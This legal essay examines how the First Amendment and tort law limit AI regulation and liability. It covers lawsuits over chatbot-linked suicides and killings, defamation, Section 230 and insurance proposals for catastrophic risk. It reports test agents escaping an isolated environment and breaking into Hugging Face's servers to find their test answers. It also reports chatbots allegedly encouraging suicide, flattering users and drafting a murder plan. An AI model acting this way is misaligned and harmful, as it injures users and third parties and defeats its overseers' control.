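Minnesota could keep the main purpose of HF 1606 and remove most of its constitutional problems. A redrafted version might bar companies from offering a service that makes, without the person's consent, realistic images of an identifiable person's genitals or a woman's bare breasts, or of an identifiable person in a sexual act. It would apply only if the company knows that the service is making such images or consciously ignores a substantial risk that it is. Consent would not be a defence for images of children. The law would exempt medical, legal and news uses, and images that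 viewers would recognise as satire. A company that kept effective safeguards would not count as reckless.

This version would still be content-based. It would resemble the law that survived strict scrutiny in *Casillas*, but that law punished spreading images, so a court would also have to accept that making one is harmful enough to ban. Each change also leaves some victims unprotected.

| Change | Objection it answers | What the law then misses |
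|---|---|---|
| Fewer body parts | The law covers sumo wrestlers and swimmers | A realistic fake of a classmate in underwear |
| Lack of consent | Adults may edit pictures of themselves | Users who falsely claim to have permission |
| Knowledge or recklessness | *Smith* and *Counterman* | People harmed before the company learns of the problem, or when a good filter fails |
| Exemptions for satire and news | The law restricts political speech | Cruel fakes that the maker passes off as a joke |

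The state-of-mind requirement probably leaves the largest gap, because people can run open-weight models on their own computers. HF 1606 covers downloadable programs as well as websites, so the state could try to use it against someone who publishes an image model that others then use for nudification. Under the redraft, the state would have to prove what the publisher knew about what strangers were doing with the model on their own computers. Neither version punishes the user. Minnesota's separate deepfake law applies to people who distribute the images, so a man who makes fake nudes of adult women on his own laptop and shows no one would not violate any of these laws.

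## When does the First Amendment block damages for harm caused by AI?

People hurt by AI can sue for damages even if no legislature has banned the use that harmed them. One tracker had counted nearly 100 such suits against AI developers by August 2026 (Tone 2026, *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*). Many of the plaintiffs blame a chatbot for bad advice, a suicide or a killing. The companies tend to reply that a chatbot produces words, and that the First Amendment limits the damages a court can award for words. That defence is stronger when the harm came from a message than when it came from an action the system took.

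### Damages as government action

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can limit damages even when one private party sues another, because a state uses its power when its courts make someone pay for speaking. This is true even if the rule comes from judges and not from a statute. The case began in 1960, when supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. placed an advertisement in the *New York Times* that contained factual errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Court held that a public official suing for libel must prove the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was.

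Tone, writing for FIRE, thinks the fear of large verdicts will affect AI companies even more than newspapers because, like the bookseller in *Smith*, they cannot check everything they supply. Their caution would be a real loss for users. But *Sullivan* changed what libel plaintiffs had to prove without abolishing libel suits, so this concern does not mean that every suit over a chatbot's answers must fail.

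*Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) extended the principle to emotional harm. Members of the Westboro Baptist Church had picketed near the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a Marine killed in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". His father won $5 million after the trial judge reduced the jury's award, but the Supreme Court threw out the award by eight votes to one. The law against inflicting emotional distress doesn't single out any topic, but the jury had to decide that the picketers' message was outrageous to hold them liable, and jurors tend to judge a message outrageous when they hate the view it expresses.

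*AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) interprets *Snyder v. Phelps* as supporting a broad rule that a tort claim is content-based whenever a court must examine the message to decide it. Under that rule, a grieving parent's suit over a chatbot's cruel or seductive replies would face strict scrutiny. But *Snyder* is narrower, because the Court relied heavily on the fact that the picketers' signs addressed public issues and were displayed on public land. The Court also said that speech on purely private matters gets less protection. A chatbot's conversation with a lonely teenager about his feelings would fall into that category.

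### The mushroom guide

In 1988 two mushroom hunters relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit rejected their suit against the publisher in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). It reasoned that the ideas in a book, unlike its paper and binding, are not a product, so product liability law does not apply to false statements in it. The court also refused to make publishers check the accuracy of their books, because it feared that nobody would then risk writing about how to cut trees or keep bees.

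Tone would apply *Winter* to most of what people ask chatbots. He also compares chatbot answers to advice from a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a coal operator taunted a visiting businessman into jumping into a trench full of water, where he drowned. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the operator was not liable for the taunts, because an adult of sound mind can ignore what he hears. On this view, a person who follows a chatbot's wrong answer about a leaky roof has no claim against its developer.

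Both comparisons fit general information better than personal advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's inaccurate answers, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off her seizure medicine. They say this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. Unlike a chatbot, a book cannot ask a reader what dose she takes. A doctor who gave a patient the same schedule could not avoid a malpractice suit by arguing that it was only words.

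Although the publisher won in *Winter*, the decision also leaves room for claims against AI companies. Putnam had neither written nor edited the mushroom guide, whereas an AI company builds the system that composes the answer. The court also accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, and said that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be one too. A chatbot used to calculate a dose looks more like the chart, while one that explains the history of epilepsy treatment looks more like the book.

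### The murder manual

The most useful precedent for plaintiffs is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin published *Hit Man*, a book of instructions for contract killers. In 1993, a man who had bought the book followed many of its directions when he murdered a woman, her son and the boy's nurse. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. The Fourth Circuit let the suit go ahead, and Paladin later settled.

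In *Rice*, Paladin conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book to plan murders for hire. The court stressed this concession and the book's detail, and it distinguished Paladin from a publisher or broadcaster that merely foresees misuse. An AI developer will not make such a concession. Most developers forbid users to plan crimes with their models and train the models to refuse, so *Rice* offers little support for holding developers responsible as accomplices merely because someone gets past the safeguards.

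A chatbot's output may be closer to help with a particular murder than anything in *Hit Man*. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, a suit filed in November 2026 alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. The First Amendment would not protect a human friend who wrote that plan knowing what it was for. The case against OpenAI is harder because the software had the details, but the people at the company probably did not.

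Tone relies on a 2023 case in which families of people killed by terrorists sued Twitter for failing to remove terrorist accounts. The Supreme Court ruled for Twitter because its failure to act did not amount to aiding and abetting. The decision gives AI companies only limited help because it interpreted a federal statute, not the First Amendment. Twitter also had not written the terrorists' messages, whereas an AI system that drafts a murder plan produces the content itself, even if no employee intended it to.

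### What each claim blames

Negligence is carelessness that breaches a legal duty and injures someone. In a case about words, the duty is usually the hardest part to establish. Courts readily find that a psychiatrist advising a patient owes a duty, but they have refused to find that a musician owes one to his fans. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California court dismissed a suit by parents who blamed Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" for their son's death. California law also requires a very high degree of foreseeability when the injury is a suicide. A plaintiff therefore has a stronger argument if the company ignored warnings about a particular user than if the claim is only that chatbots can upset people.

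In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended for several weeks, Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. His former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions. The judge could keep the account suspended without deciding whether anything ChatGPT wrote was wrongful, though a long ban could raise questions about the man's own right to use the tool.

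In a defective design claim, the court decides whether the maker should have built the product differently. In many states the plaintiff must identify a feasible alternative that would have been safer. Such claims give chatbot plaintiffs an advantage because courts can hold a manufacturer strictly liable. But the plaintiff must first persuade the court that the chatbot is a product. The National Law Review notes that developers may also argue that AI does not fit the usual test for a design defect. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) points out that, even if those arguments fail, plaintiffs must still prove causation, which can be difficult when someone had other reasons for despair.

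Some design claims concern missing safeguards that would work the same way whatever anyone says, such as age checks or parental controls. Others would require the company to change what its model says, such as a claim that it should have trained the model not to encourage self-harm. Lawyers plead both as design defects, but the second kind raises a much greater First Amendment problem.

A failure-to-warn claim can be less threatening to speech, because a warning doesn't restrict the chatbot's answers. It still compels the company to speak, so a court might ask whether the warning is factual and uncontroversial, as it would for a disclosure law. "This is a computer program and can make mistakes" should pass easily. The *Winter* court refused even to require the publisher to warn readers that its book might be incomplete or unchecked. A chatbot warning may be easier to justify, because readers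 already know what a book is, while a 14-year-old may not know how a chatbot produces expressions of love.

Plaintiffs also use the same words to claim that the company should have alerted someone else. In the suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI answers that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. This is mainly a tort law argument. A duty to call the police about a specific threat would not depend on whether the chatbot's replies were protected speech, although it would create obvious privacy problems.

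State officials can also avoid the dispute over outputs by suing over what the company's own executives and marketers said. The First Amendment doesn't protect false claims about a product's safety in an advertisement, whether or not it protects the words the product generates. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT aggressively while hiding its risks (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to serve as a model for other plaintiffs.

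In defamation, unlike a missing age check, the whole injury comes from a message. Defamation is also the claim that the First Amendment most clearly allows, since courts have spent sixty years working out which false statements can support damages. In the first American test of an AI defamation claim, radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he stood accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not proved fault or damages. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the decision seemed to suggest that the First Amendment protects chatbot outputs.

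A later plaintiff, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, has got further. He sued Google over false statements its AI had made about him, and on July 24, 2026 a Delaware judge let the case proceed past a motion to dismiss, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Google may still not have to pay damages, but the ruling means that developers cannot count on ending every such suit at the start by pointing out that a machine made the statement.

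### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on chatbots and free speech came from a lawsuit over a suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets people converse with fictional characters. He died in February 2024, moments after telling a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*, that he would "come home right now". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google that October. She alleged that Character Technologies had programmed its chatbots to pass themselves off as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

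Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the whole case. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, the company cited decades of decisions rejecting similar suits over music, films and games, and argued that awarding Garcia damages would violate its users' right to receive speech. In one of those cases, which had very similar facts, a mother blamed the game *Dungeons & Dragons* for her son's suicide, saying he could no longer tell fantasy from reality. The Sixth Circuit ruled for the game's maker, partly because the only way to keep the game from every fragile player would be to stop selling it.

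In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's replies were speech. The company's lawyers had compared a chatbot to a video-game character but, in her view, had not explained the similarity. Courthouse News quotes her as finding that they had not shown why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech.

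Conway left open whether the chatbot's outputs are protected speech, but people on both sides have described her ruling as bigger than it was. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, summarized it as holding that the outputs are not protected speech because they lack human intention. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, stresses the qualifier "at this stage" and thinks she was uncomfortable with the legal issues. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticizes her analysis as cursory. That criticism is partly fair because a court that recognizes a right to receive the chatbot's words needs to explain what those words are.

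Her ruling on product liability may be more durable. Conway treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expression within it. The alleged defects included the failure to confirm users' ages. The same distinction was made in *Winter* between a book's binding and its text. She dismissed only the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because she did not find the alleged conduct outrageous enough, Reason reported. Google remained in the case because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it helped develop the technology.

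The company tried to appeal immediately, but Conway refused permission in July 2025, according to the National Law Review. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026. No appeals court reviewed her order, no jury heard the evidence, and other judges are free to disagree with her.

### The suits against OpenAI and Google

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether the First Amendment bars a suit against OpenAI or Google over a suicide or a killing. Most rulings so far have concerned procedure. In one case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions that people were plotting against him. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause the case because the mother's estate was suing in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, reasoning that the state case might not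 settle everything because it focuses on her death and the federal case focuses on his. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) lists strict liability and negligence among the claims in both suits.

Many of the other ChatGPT cases are now before a single state judge in San Francisco, Ethan Schulman. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that in August he appointed a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. The plaintiffs object to the chatbot's "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to agree with and flatter users, and say OpenAI released it without adequate testing. A decision on those claims would affect far more families than *Garcia* did.

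Google faces a suit over the death of Gavalas, a Florida man who started using its Gemini chatbot in August 2025. The suit appears to be the first wrongful-death case about Gemini, according to Bloomberg's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Gavalas's father alleges that the chatbot sent his son on a series of violent "missions" tied to real companies and places before his son killed himself. In June 2026 the plaintiffs told the court that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). The widow in the Florida State case made a similar reply to OpenAI in October, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

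These plaintiffs are taking a risk by relying on the broadest version of their argument. A judge who agrees with Volokh and Sunstein that chatbot answers are obviously speech may still hold a company responsible for a feature. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a complaint filed on November 4, targets both answers and features. It describes a 13-year-old who began using Gemini on a school laptop and was soon exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The complaint challenges what Gemini told her, including its alleged help in planning her suicide. It also alleges that the chatbot simply appeared in her search engine and that Google never alerted her parents or school. A jury could assess those choices without ruling on any opinion Gemini expressed.

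### Do design claims only relabel content claims?

Critics call this division artificial. Lyons argues that the harm in *Garcia* came entirely from what the chatbot said, so calling the words a design defect should not change the test. A case against Netflix supports him. A family blamed the series *13 Reasons Why*, which depicts a teenager's suicide, for their daughter's death. To avoid cases like *Winter*, they sued over the algorithm that had recommended the series and over Netflix's failure to warn. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the suit, reasoning, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

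The objection is right about many pleadings but fails as a general rule, because the law allows some liability for harm that depends on content. For example, a state may punish a cinema for admitting a child to a pornographic film without checking the child's age. What the law requires the company to change matters more than whether words played a part in the harm. Age checks burden adults with proving their age but don't otherwise change their conversations, whereas an order to stop discussing suicide would affect novelists, nurses and people who want help.

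Courts have drawn similar lines for social media. In the California litigation over addictive platforms, Judge Carolyn Kuhl lets plaintiffs challenge how a platform works but not "hold the provider liable for allowing that content to exist", according to Mekelburg's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*. She had earlier ruled that the platforms were not "products", but still allowed negligence claims. So even if a court rules that ChatGPT is not a product, plaintiffs may still have a case, but they would have to prove negligence.

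In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts addictive feeds for minors. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that took California's side, says the order rejected the companies' broad claim that such features are speech. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because a feed arranges posts that exist apart from it, while a chatbot's feature and its message may be the same words.

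| Alleged flaw | What a jury must judge | Strength of the speech defence |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | Whether the company should have found out who its users were | Weak |
| No time limits or parental controls | Whether those controls would have been reasonable | Weak |
| A chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist | Whether a false statement about the service misled someone | Fairly weak |
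| Flattery and constant agreement | Whether the replies were too agreeable, perhaps on any topic | Uncertain |
| Encouragement of suicide | Whether particular words were wrongful | Strongest, if outputs are speech |

A trial would often involve several of these flaws at once. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar mixture in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), after white merchants in Mississippi sued over a civil-rights boycott that involved both peaceful persuasion and some violence. The Court held that the merchants could recover only the losses that the unlawful conduct caused. If outputs are protected, a jury in a chatbot case would likewise have to decide how much a missing age check contributed to a death, separately from the conversation. That would be very difficult, but plaintiffs with good evidence about a feature should have the chance to try.

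Even the claims in the table's last row might succeed. Lyons expects strict scrutiny to defeat them, and AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* suggests that plaintiffs would generally have to meet the demanding test for incitement. But in 2019 Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her suicidal boyfriend by text and telephone to kill himself, and rejected her First Amendment defence. Minnesota's highest court has held that the state may ban assisting a particular person's suicide but not encouraging suicide in general. Both cases concerned people who knew whom they were addressing. A plaintiff suing an AI company would still have to connect the chatbot's conduct to something the company knew or should have known.

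### Section 230

AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content. The immunity concerns "third-party content", as a California court put it in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), but a chatbot's answer is normally new text that no third party wrote. In an early case about advertisements on social media, a court accepted that a platform's generative AI tools might make it a "creator" of unlawful material and so remove its immunity, though Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the decision does not bind other courts. The two defences are also in some tension, because a company can hardly claim that an answer is its own expression under the First Amendment and someone else's under Section 230. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) argues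 that whatever loses Section 230 protection should gain First Amendment protection, but doubts that courts will follow this logic after Judge Davila's order.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents reached the internet and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets.

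California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively but removed safeguards during experiments and used a test environment with exploitable flaws, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Bonta says the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

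The state is suing for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares, and for violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, restitution, the surrender of any resulting profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement to customers as a separate violation, as a California court did when it penalised Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh.

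OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. No court has ruled on the claims.

A speech defence looks much weaker here than in *Garcia*. The agents entered computers without permission, using commands that had no human audience, and the harm did not come from anyone at Hugging Face reading an agent's words and acting on them. Even Tone, who would protect nearly all chatbot advice, accepts that ordinary tort law can govern what an AI system does to other people's property.

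A 2003 California case shows how courts can separate a message from an intrusion even when both travel over a network. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent emails criticizing the company to thousands of its workers, and Intel sued him for trespass to its computers. The state's Supreme Court ruled for Hamidi because he had not broken through any security barrier or impaired the machines. Intel was really objecting to its staff reading what he wrote, whereas Hugging Face would be objecting to a break-in, regardless of whether the agents wrote anything a person could read.

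OpenAI's better arguments probably come from tort law. Nuisance requires more than harm to one company, so Bonta has to show that unsafe tests threaten the public at large. He argues that anything connected to the internet could be the next target, and he cites later discoveries of attacks on other systems, including foreign government databases of health information. OpenAI might reply that legislators should deal with such a widespread risk, not a judge applying a general statute.

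Two parts of the suit do involve speech. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it promised strict controls and constant monitoring. OpenAI could argue that some of those statements were part of a debate about AI policy, not advertising. California courts are unlikely to be very receptive, because in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) the state's Supreme Court treated Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech. It allowed a false advertising suit even though the factories were politically controversial.

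The First Amendment question also depends on the remedy. An order to isolate test computers from the internet and watch them closely would regulate conduct, much like a rule for a laboratory that handles viruses. But Bonta also objects to the development of dangerous models, and a judge might forbid OpenAI to train certain models until it can contain them. That order would work like a development rule imposed by a court, and OpenAI could then argue that training is a step toward speech. It would have to explain why that argument protects a training run whose agents have already broken into someone else's servers.

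## How far do liability and use rules reduce the risk from powerful AI?

If a court counts violations narrowly, California's penalties against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in will probably be too small to change how the company runs its tests. A suit can overcome every First Amendment defence and still do little for safety. Liability prevents harm only if the prospect of paying changes what developers do beforehand, and a ban on a harmful use has to deter the people most tempted to break it.

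### How the threat of damages works

Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $50 million in damage, and the developer could remove it for $300,000. If the developer expects to pay for any damage, leaving the flaw in place costs it $500,000 on average, so it will fix the flaw. If the repair cost $2 million, the developer would leave the flaw in place, which would also be better for society because the repair would cost more than the expected damage it prevents. Liability can lead developers to make these choices even when no official knows about the flaw.

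Shavell (2005), an economist at Harvard Law School, explains that people who can pay for all the harm they might cause have an incentive to take up a risky activity only if its benefits exceed the expected harm, and then to take the right amount of care.

In his work on accident law, Shavell also compares liability with safety regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than officials about a risk and how to reduce it. It also saves administrative work, because courts act only after an injury, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might do, or would probably escape a suit because victims could not trace the harm to it.

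For AI these considerations conflict. Developers know far more about their models than officials do. But Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody yet understands some of the worst risks well, including the risk that a model will evade human control. No company could afford to pay for the harm these risks could cause.

Another advantage of liability is that a judge in a damages case looks at what happened, while legislators writing a statute like SB 1047 have to predict which models will be dangerous and how. Negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property, as Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explained in Lawfare in 2024. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* calls tort liability "ambient" because it applies unless a law provides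 otherwise. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* considers both models that cause harm themselves and models that people use to cause it. The same duty of care can cover a stolen model, a reckless internal test and a sales agent that wrecks a customer's computer, even if no legislature has listed them.

Courts can also adapt the duty as the technology changes. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by urging a user to kill himself, a jury should be able to infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. The user's family would not have to find an expert to explain what went wrong inside the model, which would help because many such experts have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access.

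### When the harm is bigger than the company

Liability deters a company less when the company could not pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986) analysed such defendants, whom lawyers call "judgment proof", in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is only 1/1,000 of $50 billion, or $50 million.

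Now suppose that a $200 million precaution would halve the chance of disaster. The precaution is worth $500 million to society, so society should want the developer to take it. But it would save the developer only $25 million in expected liability, so a company that cared only about money would refuse. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $400 billion in assets.

Liability would give the developer even less reason to take a precaution that made the disaster smaller. Halving the damage to $500 billion would also be worth $500 million to society, but nothing to the developer, which would be bankrupt either way.

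Real executives may care about more than money, and they would lose their reputations as well as their shares. But insolvency can make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused a harm it cannot pay for and is waiting for the trial. Releasing another risky model might earn enough to save the company, and the company has little left to lose if the release goes badly.

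Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that insolvency is a practical problem even without a catastrophe. The company, which had faced *Garcia* and several similar suits, filed in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cited high costs and potential litigation liabilities. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and emphasises the cost of development, so the suits were probably only one cause.

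In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is less than the debts Law360 reported, and people with unpaid injury claims are usually paid only after lenders whose loans are secured by the company's property. Families who also sued Google had a much richer defendant, but most small AI companies have no partner like Google.

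### Strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should pay for harm their AI systems cause even when the developers were careful. He compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law calls such activities abnormally dangerous and imposes strict liability on them, so a tiger's owner is liable for a bite even if the cage was well built. A plaintiff in a negligence case, by contrast, normally has to identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken. Weil argues that no such precaution may exist for AI behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent.

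Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In the lawsuits Ramakrishnan found over misbehaving models, none of the developers argued that the behaviour was unforeseeable, and all of them said they had taken reasonable precautions.

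His main objection to strict liability is that developers would bear all the costs of a useful answer while users enjoyed most of the benefit. If a model teaches programming so well that one pupil learns to steal from cryptocurrency accounts, and the developer must pay for the theft, the developer has a reason to make the model teach everyone less. It might also stop the model from answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The Supreme Court had a similar worry about booksellers in *Smith*. Weil would make up for lost benefits by subsidising useful kinds of AI. But a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about a particular question, since answering it would still bring the developer only risk.

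Geistfeld objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability might cost people more than the added safety is worth. Many injured people already have health insurance, and if companies also insure against the same injuries, customers pay for the cover twice. Strict liability would make much more of this duplicate insurance necessary.

Strict liability can also encourage less care than negligence when a company is close to insolvency. Under strict liability, a precaution only reduces the chance of having to pay, whereas a careful company pays no damages under negligence and so gains more from taking care. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause a $200 billion disaster and must choose a safety programme. The table shows the average cost of each programme to the company, including any expected damages.

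| Safety programme | Price | Remaining chance of disaster | Cost to society, including expected harm | Cost to company under strict liability | Cost to company under negligence, if courts require the advanced programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
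| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

The company would choose the basic programme under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence, but the comprehensive programme would be best for society. On Ramakrishnan's figures, negligence gives the company far too little incentive to choose the comprehensive programme, although he thinks it would encourage that choice. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the company would save money by buying the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

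### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes a more ambitious response to the problem of insolvent developers. Because nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, courts would award them earlier, when a smaller accident shows that the developer was running a catastrophic risk. The developer would compensate the victim and also pay punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened.

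In the example of the $50 billion company, the company could not pay for $950 billion of the possible harm. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, that is $950 million of expected harm it would never have to pay for. Suppose the same dangerous model also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 million accident at a hospital. If a court added punitive damages of $9.5 billion after such an accident, the company's expected payment would rise by $950 million. A precaution that halved both risks would then save the company about $500 million, as much as it is worth to society, so the company would be willing to spend $200 million on it.

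The scheme depends on warning accidents being much more common than catastrophes. If the hospital accident had only a 1 in 100 chance, the award would have to be $95 billion, and the company would again be unable to pay.

The Constitution is another obstacle. Cristian Trout warns in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the proposal might violate due process. In 2003 the Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of $145 million in a case with $1 million in ordinary damages, and said few awards of ten times the ordinary damages or more would be valid. The hospital award would be 950 times the ordinary damages. In 2007 the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and Weil's award would be for injuries that nobody had suffered. If a chatbot's output caused the accident, the developer could also object, citing *Sullivan*,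 that huge awards silence lawful speech.

Trout also doubts that developers would learn much from these awards, since juries would be guessing how closely a small accident was related to a catastrophe. Courts would therefore have to forecast disasters, and avoiding such forecasts is one of liability's main attractions.

Liability might also lead developers to work hard on eliminating small accidents without doing much about large ones, as Weil concedes in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would therefore base the award mainly on accidents whose prevention also tends to prevent a catastrophe. That is sensible, but someone would have to know which accidents those are. In an economic model by Chen et al., making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can stop them from giving AI too much autonomy. For research aimed specifically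 at extreme risks, however, liability cannot produce the best result in the model, and regulation can do better.

### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could also require developers to insure against harm they could not afford to pay for. An insurer that covered the whole $1 trillion would have to charge at least $1 billion for a 1 in 1,000 risk. A developer would take the $200 million precaution if doing so lowered its premium by $500 million. Weil now combines mandatory insurance with his other proposals. In a talk described in Harvard's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he proposed insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

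In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) models his proposal for AI liability on the nuclear power industry. A developer would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, so victims would know whom to sue, and its liability would be capped at an amount insurers could cover. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and even lobby for stricter regulation, because they would pay for accidents. He does not present this as a substitute for regulation.

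The upper limit is the weak point, because the developer loses its incentive to prevent harm above it, just as it does in bankruptcy. American nuclear operators share cover of roughly $16 billion, less than a fiftieth of the harm in the example. Trout therefore suggests that the government insure the largest risks and charge developers according to the danger. Officials would then need a good way to measure that danger, which is also the hard part of licensing a model. Trout admits that governments could not pay for an existential disaster either.

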